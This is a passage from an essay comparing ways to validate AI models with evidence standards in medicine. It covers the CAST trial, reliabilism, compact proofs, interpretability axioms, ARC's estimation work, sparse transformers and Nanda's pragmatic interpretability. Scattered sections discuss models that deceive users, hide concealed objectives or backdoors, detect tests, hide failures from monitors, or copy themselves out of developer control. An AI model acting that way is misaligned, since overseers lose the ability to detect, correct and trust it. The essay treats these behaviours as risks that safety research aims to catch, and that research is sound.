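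Hatherley, who defends interpretability, notes that several authors have said that preferring interpretable systems to more accurate ones may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley replies that a less accurate but interpretable system may still give patients better outcomes, since clinicians have to decide what to do with each prediction. That is a fair point against comparing models by accuracy alone, but a trial can measure whether outcomes are better by comparing patients whose doctors used one system with patients whose doctors used the other.

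The pneumonia model is usually cited in favour of reading models, but it also supports relying on testing. A reviewer who noticed that its data showed only who dies under usual care would not have needed its graphs to reject it for admissions, because nobody had tested it for that decision. This is a good objection, but acting on it means either giving up on the model or running a trial of admissions. In a trial, the asthma rule could have sent asthmatics home unless someone had found it first. The graphs let doctors find and repair the rule without putting anyone at risk.

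### Computational reliabilism

The most developed philosophical version of this position began with computer simulations, such as those that forecast epidemics or the climate. A simulation may take trillions of steps, far more than anyone could check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps that justify its result. Human limits make most computational science opaque in this sense. If justification required surveying every step, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of their own simulations.

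Durán and Formanek therefore start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Computational reliabilism applies this theory to simulations, so researchers may believe the result of a reliable simulation even though they cannot follow its steps.

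Goldman did not require people to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask for this, since otherwise a researcher could defend any simulation by asserting that it works. They accept four kinds of support:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
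- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people and the other movements between regional populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. They differed by 5–10% on how much of the population it would affect.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods of building simulations have track records, and a new simulation can inherit some credibility from the methods behind it.
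- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results fall in a plausible range.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge alone a rather weak method of support because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger because these rest on mathematics, but they offer no way to measure the difference. They also require the methods of support to be reliable themselves, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

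Durán and Formanek expected much of their account to extend to other uses of computers, and Durán, in *Beyond Transparency*, applies it to algorithms generally. But the account gives less support to a neural network than to a simulation. A climate simulation has too many steps to follow, but its equations are on paper, and a physicist can object to them. Verification checks the program against those equations. A trained network has no such equations for its task, so engineers can verify only that the training program ran as intended, which doesn't show what the network learned. For the same reason, experts have fewer assumptions to approve. Verification and expert approval, two of the four kinds of support, in effect include a review of conceptual soundness that is missing for a network.

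Robustness analysis can still work, but it tests for errors that come from one model's method rather than from the data. A readable rule learner and Caruana's graph model both linked asthma to a lower risk of death, although they worked quite differently. Their agreement was good evidence that the pattern was in the hospital records, but no evidence that it was safe to act on.

Reliability is also an average, and a few errors can matter more than all the rest. A face-recognition system might identify suspects correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, and its one error could send an innocent person to prison. Critics say that one such mistake could be enough to stop calling the system reliable. A reliabilist can set a separate, lower limit for serious errors, but showing that those errors are rare enough quickly requires more tests than anyone can run.

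### Explanations that reassure without informing

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations of a model can do harm. According to *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, they argued that current techniques may produce misleading explanations that give people unwarranted confidence in a model, so hospitals should judge complex models mainly by rigorous trials on new patients.

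Most of these techniques are post hoc, meaning that a second procedure produces the explanation after the model has made its prediction. A heat map, for example, marks the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction, but it doesn't show what the model responded to there. If the map marks the lower left lung, a doctor who sees a shadow there may assume that the model found the same shadow, when it may have responded to something else in that area. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* draws on Ghassemi and colleagues to conclude that current methods cannot give clinicians the reasons behind a prediction for an individual patient.

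Some experimental evidence supports the worry. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of clinical decision systems, cites evidence that explanations may not make users more likely to follow a system's predictions and can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an approximate explanation can still improve the accuracy of clinicians and AI working together. Both could be true of different tools. A hospital can find out which is true of its own tool by testing its clinicians with and without the explanations.

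None of this rules out explanations as validation evidence. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor is in a better position to test an explanation than a doctor with a patient waiting. If a heat map suggests that a model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the auditor can cover the label and run the model again.

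### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A plausible mechanism misled doctors in a much-discussed case from cardiology. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills unless the patient receives an electric shock. Large studies linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely because they believed this would prevent deaths.

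The trial, which began in 1987, tested that belief. Investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. They then tried the patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine while recording their heartbeats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counts 2,309 recruits by the end of March 1989. In 1,727 of them a drug suppressed the extra beats, as the theory required, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo.

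After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows:

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The difference in total deaths comes to one extra death for about every 22 patients treated:

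$$\frac{1}{56/730 - 22/725} \approx 22.$$

The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Investigators later stopped a follow-up trial of moricizine, also because of harm.

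Doctors had verified one part of the mechanism, that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats. But nobody had established that suppressing them would save lives, or that the drugs did nothing else to a damaged heart. The trial revealed the harm, but the cause of the extra deaths was still unknown when the investigators published their fuller analysis.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active when a model deceives users, suppress it, and confirm that it stays inactive. They have suppressed the feature just as the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but they still have to check the model's answers to learn whether it deceives users less often.

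It is disputed how much the case counts against mechanistic evidence in general. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts a fuller history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, in which experts disagreed at the time. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment to suppress them. Drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration then held a conference on whether trials for approval had to count deaths or could count extra beats instead. The cardiologist who led it had company support and prevented critical discussion, and the agency accepted extra beats, the cheaper measure. On Holman's account, doctors relied on a weak argument partly because its sponsors had hidden how contested it was, so the case was also a failure of effective challenge.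 The argument itself was still missing a step that only a count of deaths could fill.

### What a mechanism adds

The main opposing view in the philosophy of medicine comes from Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*. Their thesis is that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of two things, a correlation between cause and effect and a mechanism that can account for it. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, spells out the first requirement as

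$$A \not\!\perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid C,$$

which means that the cause $A$ and the effect $B$ remain statistically dependent after allowing for $C$, the other factors that might plausibly explain the link.

The second requirement is there because a correlation can be real and still not causal. Coeliac disease and HIV both became more common over the same period, for unrelated reasons. Researchers may also overlook a common cause that nobody has thought of. In Williamson's example, the largest study of mobile phones found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence of a mechanism weak. It considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and a causal link neither established nor ruled out.

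Howick raises several objections to requiring a mechanism. First, patients can die while doctors wait for one. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly fevers after childbirth, but his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Second, requiring both a mechanism and statistical evidence does not prevent mistakes. Observational studies and a plausible mechanism both suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, until a randomized trial in 2002 found higher risks instead. Drugs such as aspirin also seem to be counterexamples to the requirement.

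Williamson answers some of these objections. Establishing a claim means meeting a standard high enough to treat it as settled, but doctors can act on less when the action has little downside or delay is dangerous, so Semmelweis's colleagues did not need to wait. As for aspirin, the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and good trials can help supply that evidence. But if a trial can show that a mechanism exists just by showing an effect, requiring evidence of a mechanism adds nothing to requiring evidence of an effect, and Howick suspects this circularity. In this form, the thesis offers little support for demanding circuit diagrams from AI developers, because it does not require the details of a mechanism.

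The thesis is more useful for applying a trial's result to people who were not in it. The arrhythmia investigators wrote that they did not know whether their findings applied to other patients. Guidelines nonetheless extended the warning against flecainide to other forms of heart disease, including thickened heart muscle, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they did so without direct supporting data. The death rates cannot settle whether the guidelines were right, but knowing the mechanism might. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and persistently poor blood supply. If that is correct, patients with neither may be at much less risk, while patients with scars from some other disease may need the warning just as much.

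Williamson counts extrapolation of this kind among the thesis's main advantages, but extrapolating from mechanisms can go wrong. Researchers often understand a mechanism only partly, and one they have studied in a laboratory may work differently elsewhere. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Such extrapolation also risks circularity, because the surest way to learn that a mechanism works the same way in new patients is to study those patients. The mechanism may still be useful, because scanning new patients for scars is quicker and safer than giving them the drug and counting deaths.

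Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning on its own when the chain from treatment to outcome has no obvious gaps and the reasoning allows for complexity and chance. For example, large goitres can obstruct the airway, radiotherapy shrinks them, and clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy was generally safe. So it was reasonable to expect that radiotherapy would help patients with large goitres breathe, and a later trial found that it did. The reasoning about extra beats fails Howick's first condition.

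For neural networks, the corresponding problem is a change in the inputs. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity in medical machine learning as a problem partly because it can undermine generalisation beyond the cases tested. Researchers who know that a model detects pneumonia from lung texture have some reason to expect it to work at a new hospital. If they know it relies on the make of the scanner, they have reason to expect it to fail there, even before the hospital has any outcomes to report.

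### From drugs to AI models

The comparison with drugs has some important limits. Flecainide is the same molecule everywhere and every year, so a trial from 1989 is still useful to doctors. Developers frequently replace or retrain AI models, so a trial with ten months of follow-up might outlast the model it was testing. Also unlike drugs, current AI models can often recognise that they are being tested, and they have users who deliberately look for ways to make them misbehave.

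Frequent replacement of models is especially awkward for reliabilism, because a track record belongs to a process and someone has to specify which one. If the process is one fixed set of weights, each new release starts with no record. If it is the developer's way of training models, the record is longer, but it supports the new model only to the extent that the training has stayed the same in the respects that matter. Identifying those respects takes some understanding of how training shapes a model, which tests of the finished model do not provide.

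AI developers also have an advantage that drug companies lack, which is that they can release a model gradually and withdraw it within minutes. Take a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, in a model that will eventually get a million uses a day. If the developer first gives the model to 1% of users, it gets 10,000 uses a day, or 300,000 in a month. The chance that the fault appears at least once in that month is

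$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{300{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-3} \approx 95\%.$$

A limited release would expose users to fewer failures, with an average of three during the month compared with ten on the first day of a full release. It also provides better evidence, because the model is doing real users' tasks and has no artificial test to detect. A single round of testing before release provides neither benefit.

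However, staged release works only if someone notices the fault when it occurs, the first 1% of users resemble the rest, and the first few failures are tolerable. An error in a tax calculation can meet all three conditions. A model that hides its failures from the monitor does not meet the first, and an agent that copies itself out of the company's control does not meet the third, because the company may not get another chance to correct it.

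Tested reliability can therefore support many useful claims. One is that a particular version of a model reads retinal scans at least as accurately as the specialists it would assist, in clinics like those where it was tested. Another is that a model's error rates stay within limits for different groups of patients or borrowers, provided each group is large enough to measure. For such claims, a mechanistic account would mostly help people judge how far the results extend to new clinics or borrowers. But a track record cannot show that a model has no concealed objective, or support claims about untried settings or failures that must never happen.

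## The case that only a complete, checkable explanation counts

Some researchers agree that showing a model has no concealed objective requires looking inside it, but think most findings about a model's internals are too loose to validate anything. They think an explanation counts only if it is complete enough to imply a definite claim about what the model does, and a skeptic can check that claim. Suppose a developer reports that a feature represents asthma, and shows twenty texts that activate it. An outside reviewer may find the label plausible, but has nothing to calculate and no clear way to prove it wrong.

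Researchers have tried to meet this standard with formal proofs, statistical tests of each step in an explanation, estimates deduced from a network's weights, and models simple enough to serve as their own explanation.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The strictest option is a theorem about one particular trained network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved such theorems for very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each of their main models has about 8,300 weights, reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and should output the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

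Each theorem puts a floor under a model's accuracy. It consists of a program $C$, which reads the weights and outputs a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

$$C(\text{weights}) \le \text{accuracy}.$$

A reviewer checks the argument once, then runs the program. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

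The longest proof requires no understanding of the model. The program runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues used sequences of four because they could not feasibly check every input for longer sequences.

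To shorten the proof, the researchers worked out how the models find the largest number. A transformer uses attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the model copies what it attends to into its answer. If the input is 10, 50, 52, 3, then 52 gets about $3.4^2 \approx 12$ times as much attention as 50, and the other two get almost none. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy was 99.93% when the researchers deleted the part of the model that makes attention depend on position.

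One of the shorter proofs relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means that a model that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on inputs that mix them. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers, so the program can check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Even shorter proofs use the finding that small numbers get little attention, which lets the program group many of them together and assume the worst case for each group.

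| What the proof uses | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the model; runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention grows with a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are the same in every row, so the falling guarantees measure what the proofs lose by simplifying. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention was closer to the simple description. Reviewers can therefore use the guarantee to measure faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed explanation matches what the model computes, instead of judging whether the explanation sounds right.

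A guarantee of 95.3% is weak for safety purposes. Ordinary testing would give a higher figure, since 10,000 random inputs would typically show with 95% confidence that one of these models is right at least 99.8% of the time. The proof's advantage is that its bound is certain and covers inputs that nobody has run. But it allows failures on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a backdoor may need only one. To exclude a backdoor, researchers would need a guarantee of 100% or a theorem about the harmful behaviour itself. Gross and colleagues' method works for any property that someone can define formally, such as being the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a comparable definition of deceiving a user.

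### Why noise weakens the guarantee

Noise inside the model makes the shorter proofs much weaker. Attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, or tables of numbers. Gross and colleagues can describe the main pattern in each matrix, but the rest looks random. They do not know how these random-looking parts combine, so a proof that avoids the full multiplication has to allow for the worst combination.

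They give detailed figures for one model, in which the combined leftovers change the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the leftovers do little harm. But bounding each of the four leftovers separately and multiplying the bounds gives about 43. A proof that uses this figure cannot rule out a mistake whenever the two largest numbers are within about six of each other, although the model gets nearly all such inputs right. A method that takes less computation gives 2,732, which is too large to be useful. A cleverer calculation reduced the figure to 5.7, but they still could not keep the proof short without losing much of the guarantee.

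This model has only one layer. If the worst-case error were ten times the true error in each layer and these factors multiplied, it would be ten billion times the true error after ten layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why random errors don't build up this way. If so, better interpretability research would not fix the problem.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, and lists later work on them by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Wu and colleagues studied small networks that learn to combine permutations. This later work applies compact proofs to more tasks, but not yet to anything close to a language model.

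### Testing every step

Instead of a proof, a reviewer could ask for evidence that each step of an explanation matches a step in the network. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out conditions for this, which they call axioms. They write the explanation as a program that a person can read, and divide the program and the network into the same number of steps. They also need a way to translate the network's activations into the program's symbols, and a way to translate back. The four main axioms come from asking two questions about single steps and about sequences of steps:

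| Question | One step at a time | All steps from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program's intermediate result match the network's? | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| If the program replaces that part of the network, does the final answer stay the same? | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Prefix equivalence, for example, requires that for each step $i$,

$$P\big[\alpha_i(\text{network's state after step } i) = \text{program's state after step } i\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

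where $\alpha_i$ translates activations into symbols and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the reviewer will accept. The right-hand column of the table is there because small errors can accumulate. In the worst case, twenty steps that are each wrong 5% of the time could together be wrong every time.

Anyone with the network, the program and the translations can check the axioms by running test inputs and counting mismatches. This takes little compute, but as with other tests, a run of $n$ inputs with no mismatches cannot rule out a mismatch rate of up to about $3/n$.

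Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with roughly 400,000 weights on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a formula of ten clauses, such as "A is true or C is false", using up to five true-or-false variables. The network must determine whether any assignment of values satisfies all ten clauses, and it was right 99.76% of the time. The researchers concluded that the first layer sorts the input into clauses and the second tests assignments, of which there are only 32. In the second layer, each of 34 neurons responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and one strongly active neuron is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable".

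The first step matched on every test formula, if one ignores the order of the two conditions within a clause. For the neurons, the researchers tried two descriptions. In the simpler one, a neuron becomes active if any assignment on its list works. In the more complicated one, some assignments can also make it less active. The upper limits on the error rates were:

| Test | Simpler description | More complicated description |
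|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the final answer when substituted for the network's first two steps | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simpler description matches the network's final answers better but its internal workings less well. A reviewer who looked only at outputs would choose it. That might be fine for predicting answers to similar formulas, but it would be risky for predicting how the network would behave on unfamiliar ones.

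Palumbo and colleagues also tested a famous explanation of a network that does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder, as when 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. The network divides by 113 instead of 12. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues had worked out that it turns each number into a set of angles, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

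$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right)$$

for five values of $k$. When $c$ is the right remainder, every cosine equals 1, so the right answer gets the highest score.

This explanation satisfied all four axioms with no mismatches. But for one internal step, the researchers counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they compared the states' numerical values directly, rounded to one decimal place, they never matched. So the explanation captures what matters for the answer but not everything the network computes, and a reviewer has to examine the definition of a match as carefully as the error rate.

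An explanation of one network may also be false of another trained for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes how researchers named the angle method the "clock" algorithm and then found networks that had learned a different one, which they called "pizza". A developer who retrains a model would therefore have to validate the explanation again.

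### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to estimate a network's behaviour without relying on test inputs or settling for the pessimistic bounds that proofs give. Its heuristic arguments make these estimates from the network's structure, using reasonable but unproven assumptions, such as that two parts of the network vary independently.

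ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, that each holds once in a million times, and that the network's structure gives reason to treat them as independent. The estimated probability of catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Random testing would take about $10^{18}$ samples to measure this failure rate, whereas about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately. Using those separate estimates would largely overcome the statistical limit on testing for rare failures, but the result would be badly wrong if the conditions were connected in a way nobody had noticed. ARC replies that any such connection has a structural cause, which a better explanation could include.

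ARC's estimators must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose we expect a network's average output to be 0 based on its known structure, but the output is 1 on all of the hundred inputs that someone tries. A statistician who had drawn those inputs at random would put the average near 1. ARC's method corrects the estimate for those hundred inputs alone, until someone supplies a structural reason to expect 1 on the others. This makes the approach attractive for guarding against concealment, because a deceptive model's good behaviour in tests would not by itself improve the estimate of its behaviour on other inputs.

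ARC conjectures that such estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling. Roughly, for any network there should be an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of its weights, from which an algorithm can produce an estimate satisfying

$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \times (\text{variance of the output})$$

in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Sampling achieves this on average. Since an explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer, the full conjecture asks for accuracy across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

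ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would read them instead. Outsiders could check how accurate the algorithm's estimates had been on other networks, but a doctor could not look at the explanation and object to the asthma rule. That would weaken effective challenge, even if the estimates were excellent.

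ARC has made its clearest progress on untrained networks. According to a talk on its earlier work, *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a network's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, and the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights. In May 2026 ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presented an algorithm that estimates the average output of such networks without running them, by tracking the distribution of activations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, about 330,000 weights, the best versions beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. They could also estimate some probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to measure, with an error below 30%. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these algorithms.

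Training makes a network useful, but it also creates structure that the algorithm does not track. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how hard that structure is to explain. Several of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 weights, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights and was right 98.5% of the time. The analysis led the researchers to build a better version by hand, which was right 99.99% of the time. For a network with 432 weights, they worked out what five of the 16 neurons do, but could not deduce the network's accuracy as efficiently as they could measure it by sampling.

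Outsiders have also tried to interpret the 432-weight network. In the discussion thread *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader fitted a simple formula to four neurons, and another found that the network's internal state follows a spiral whose angle encodes the position. Someone replied asking for an accuracy estimate based on deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. The second reader reported getting close but had not produced one.

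Palumbo and colleagues explained a network of 400,000 weights, while ARC could not explain one of 432, mostly because ARC's standard is stricter. Palumbo and colleagues could check their program by running the network on thousands of formulas and seeing whether the two agreed. ARC does not count such agreement as understanding.

### Building models to be readable

A developer could avoid much of this work by starting with a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about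 the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. When data comes in meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences, a simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one. The pneumonia model is an example. But language models work with text, which has no such columns, and no one has written a short list of rules for a task such as drafting a contract.

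To try to make language models easier to understand, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept across many neurons.

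To measure readability, they used 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping good performance, fixing the removed parts at their average activations. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

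The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes, and a person can follow all 9 of its connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. At the end of the text, attention finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. Supporters of complete explanations want results like this because the explanation implied a specific failure that anyone could test.

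Readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At that ratio, matching a dense model that cost $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For the circuits they did explain, they chose tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day.

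*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This would help a reviewer go through a model piece by piece, as doctors did with the pneumonia graphs, instead of starting from a task that someone thought to examine.

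Gao and colleagues suggest building readable sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to learn which circuits to look for in larger models. They do not propose replacing the most capable models with sparse ones. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. So far, they have shown this only for simple coding tasks, but they hope to do the same for a narrow but important subject such as deception, and think the result could be useful in safety cases.

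In the 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao makes a more general case for ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand networks completely. Gao compares it to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what software is doing at each step, instead of guessing from printed output. Seeing the internal steps matters most when two explanations predict the same outputs, as with an honest model and a scheming one. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better foresee when it will stop working, and that researchers can measure their progress by how small and faithful their circuits are. The first argument depends on reaching nearly full understanding, but the others could justify the research without it.

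### Effort or principle?

The obvious objection is that none of these methods comes near the models that people use, the largest of which have trillions of weights.

| Method | Scale reached | What a reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proof (Gross and colleagues) | About 8,300 weights | A guaranteed minimum accuracy |
| Axioms (Palumbo and colleagues) | About 400,000 weights | An error rate for each step |
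| Full understanding (ARC) | 32 weights | Accuracy deduced from the weights |
| Estimates for random networks (ARC) | About 330,000 untrained weights | An average output or a rare-event probability |
| Sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Readable circuits for a few simple tasks |

Part of the gap exists because researchers have spent little time on fully explaining slightly complicated networks, which ARC considers a mistake. Much of this work could be automated, and automation suits this approach particularly well because a reviewer can check a proof without trusting whoever or whatever found it. Better software and training methods could also make sparse models more efficient.

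Other obstacles look more fundamental. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the inefficiency of sparse models to basic constraints, and do not expect these models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, a complete explanation might exist but be too long for anyone to read. Worst-case proofs have a separate problem with accumulating noise, which ARC's estimates could avoid by giving up certainty.

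In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation in principle, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising results eventually. The director gives less than even odds that researchers can find the explanation with about as much effort as training the network took, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass its researchers. The argument from history is weaker for trained networks than for physics, because networks, unlike physical laws, are selected for how well they do on tests.

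Cryptography suggests a limit in principle on what anyone can learn from the finished model alone. A researcher at ARC points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no feasible inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to follow the whole of training and record the network's structure as it forms, although it has not yet fully solved even one non-trivial example. If the plan works, an independent reviewer would need a trustworthy record of training as well as the weights.

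By this standard, no one can yet validate a leading language model from its internals. Supporters of the standard can accept this and conclude that developers should restrict what such models are allowed to do. Researchers who favour pragmatic interpretability, which aims for useful partial findings, think the standard is too strict because reviewers in other fields routinely act on incomplete explanations.

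## The case for partial understanding as one line of evidence among several

Neel Nanda, who led the work explaining the modular-addition network, used to think that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He withdrew that view in May 2025, soon after Amodei called for an MRI scan for AI. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he recommends internal methods as one imperfect safeguard among several. He also argues that current research, on internals or behaviour, is unlikely to make anyone highly confident that a superintelligent system is safe.

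### An uneven standard

The usual argument for looking inside models is that a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily than its internal computation. Nanda calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because internal methods share the flaws used to reject behavioural tests. Even without deception, superposition mixes features together, and the best tools only approximate what a network computes.

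Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. That is hard for any method to achieve, since it requires being very sure about a complicated property of a complicated system in situations nobody can predict. Nanda is less sure that the problem is permanent, and admits that large numbers of AI researchers working on interpretability might solve it.

It is especially hard to show that something is absent from a model. Researchers who look for a particular deceptive circuit and find none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule it out. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9%, they could run only that part and discard the rest. Replies pointed out that existing explanations covered perhaps 20–50% of even the small parts of a model they addressed. A sparse autoencoder's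 reconstruction could also carry information that nobody had understood, for example in the exact strengths of its features.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach, pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers pick a safety problem, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

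The team was disappointed with the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools, which is where the worrying behaviour now occurs. The team had also spent much of 2024 reducing the approximation error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how small the error had to be for the results to be useful. The researchers learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. Their prediction that classifiers built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data was mostly false, but the autoencoders were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, as the pneumonia graphs were.

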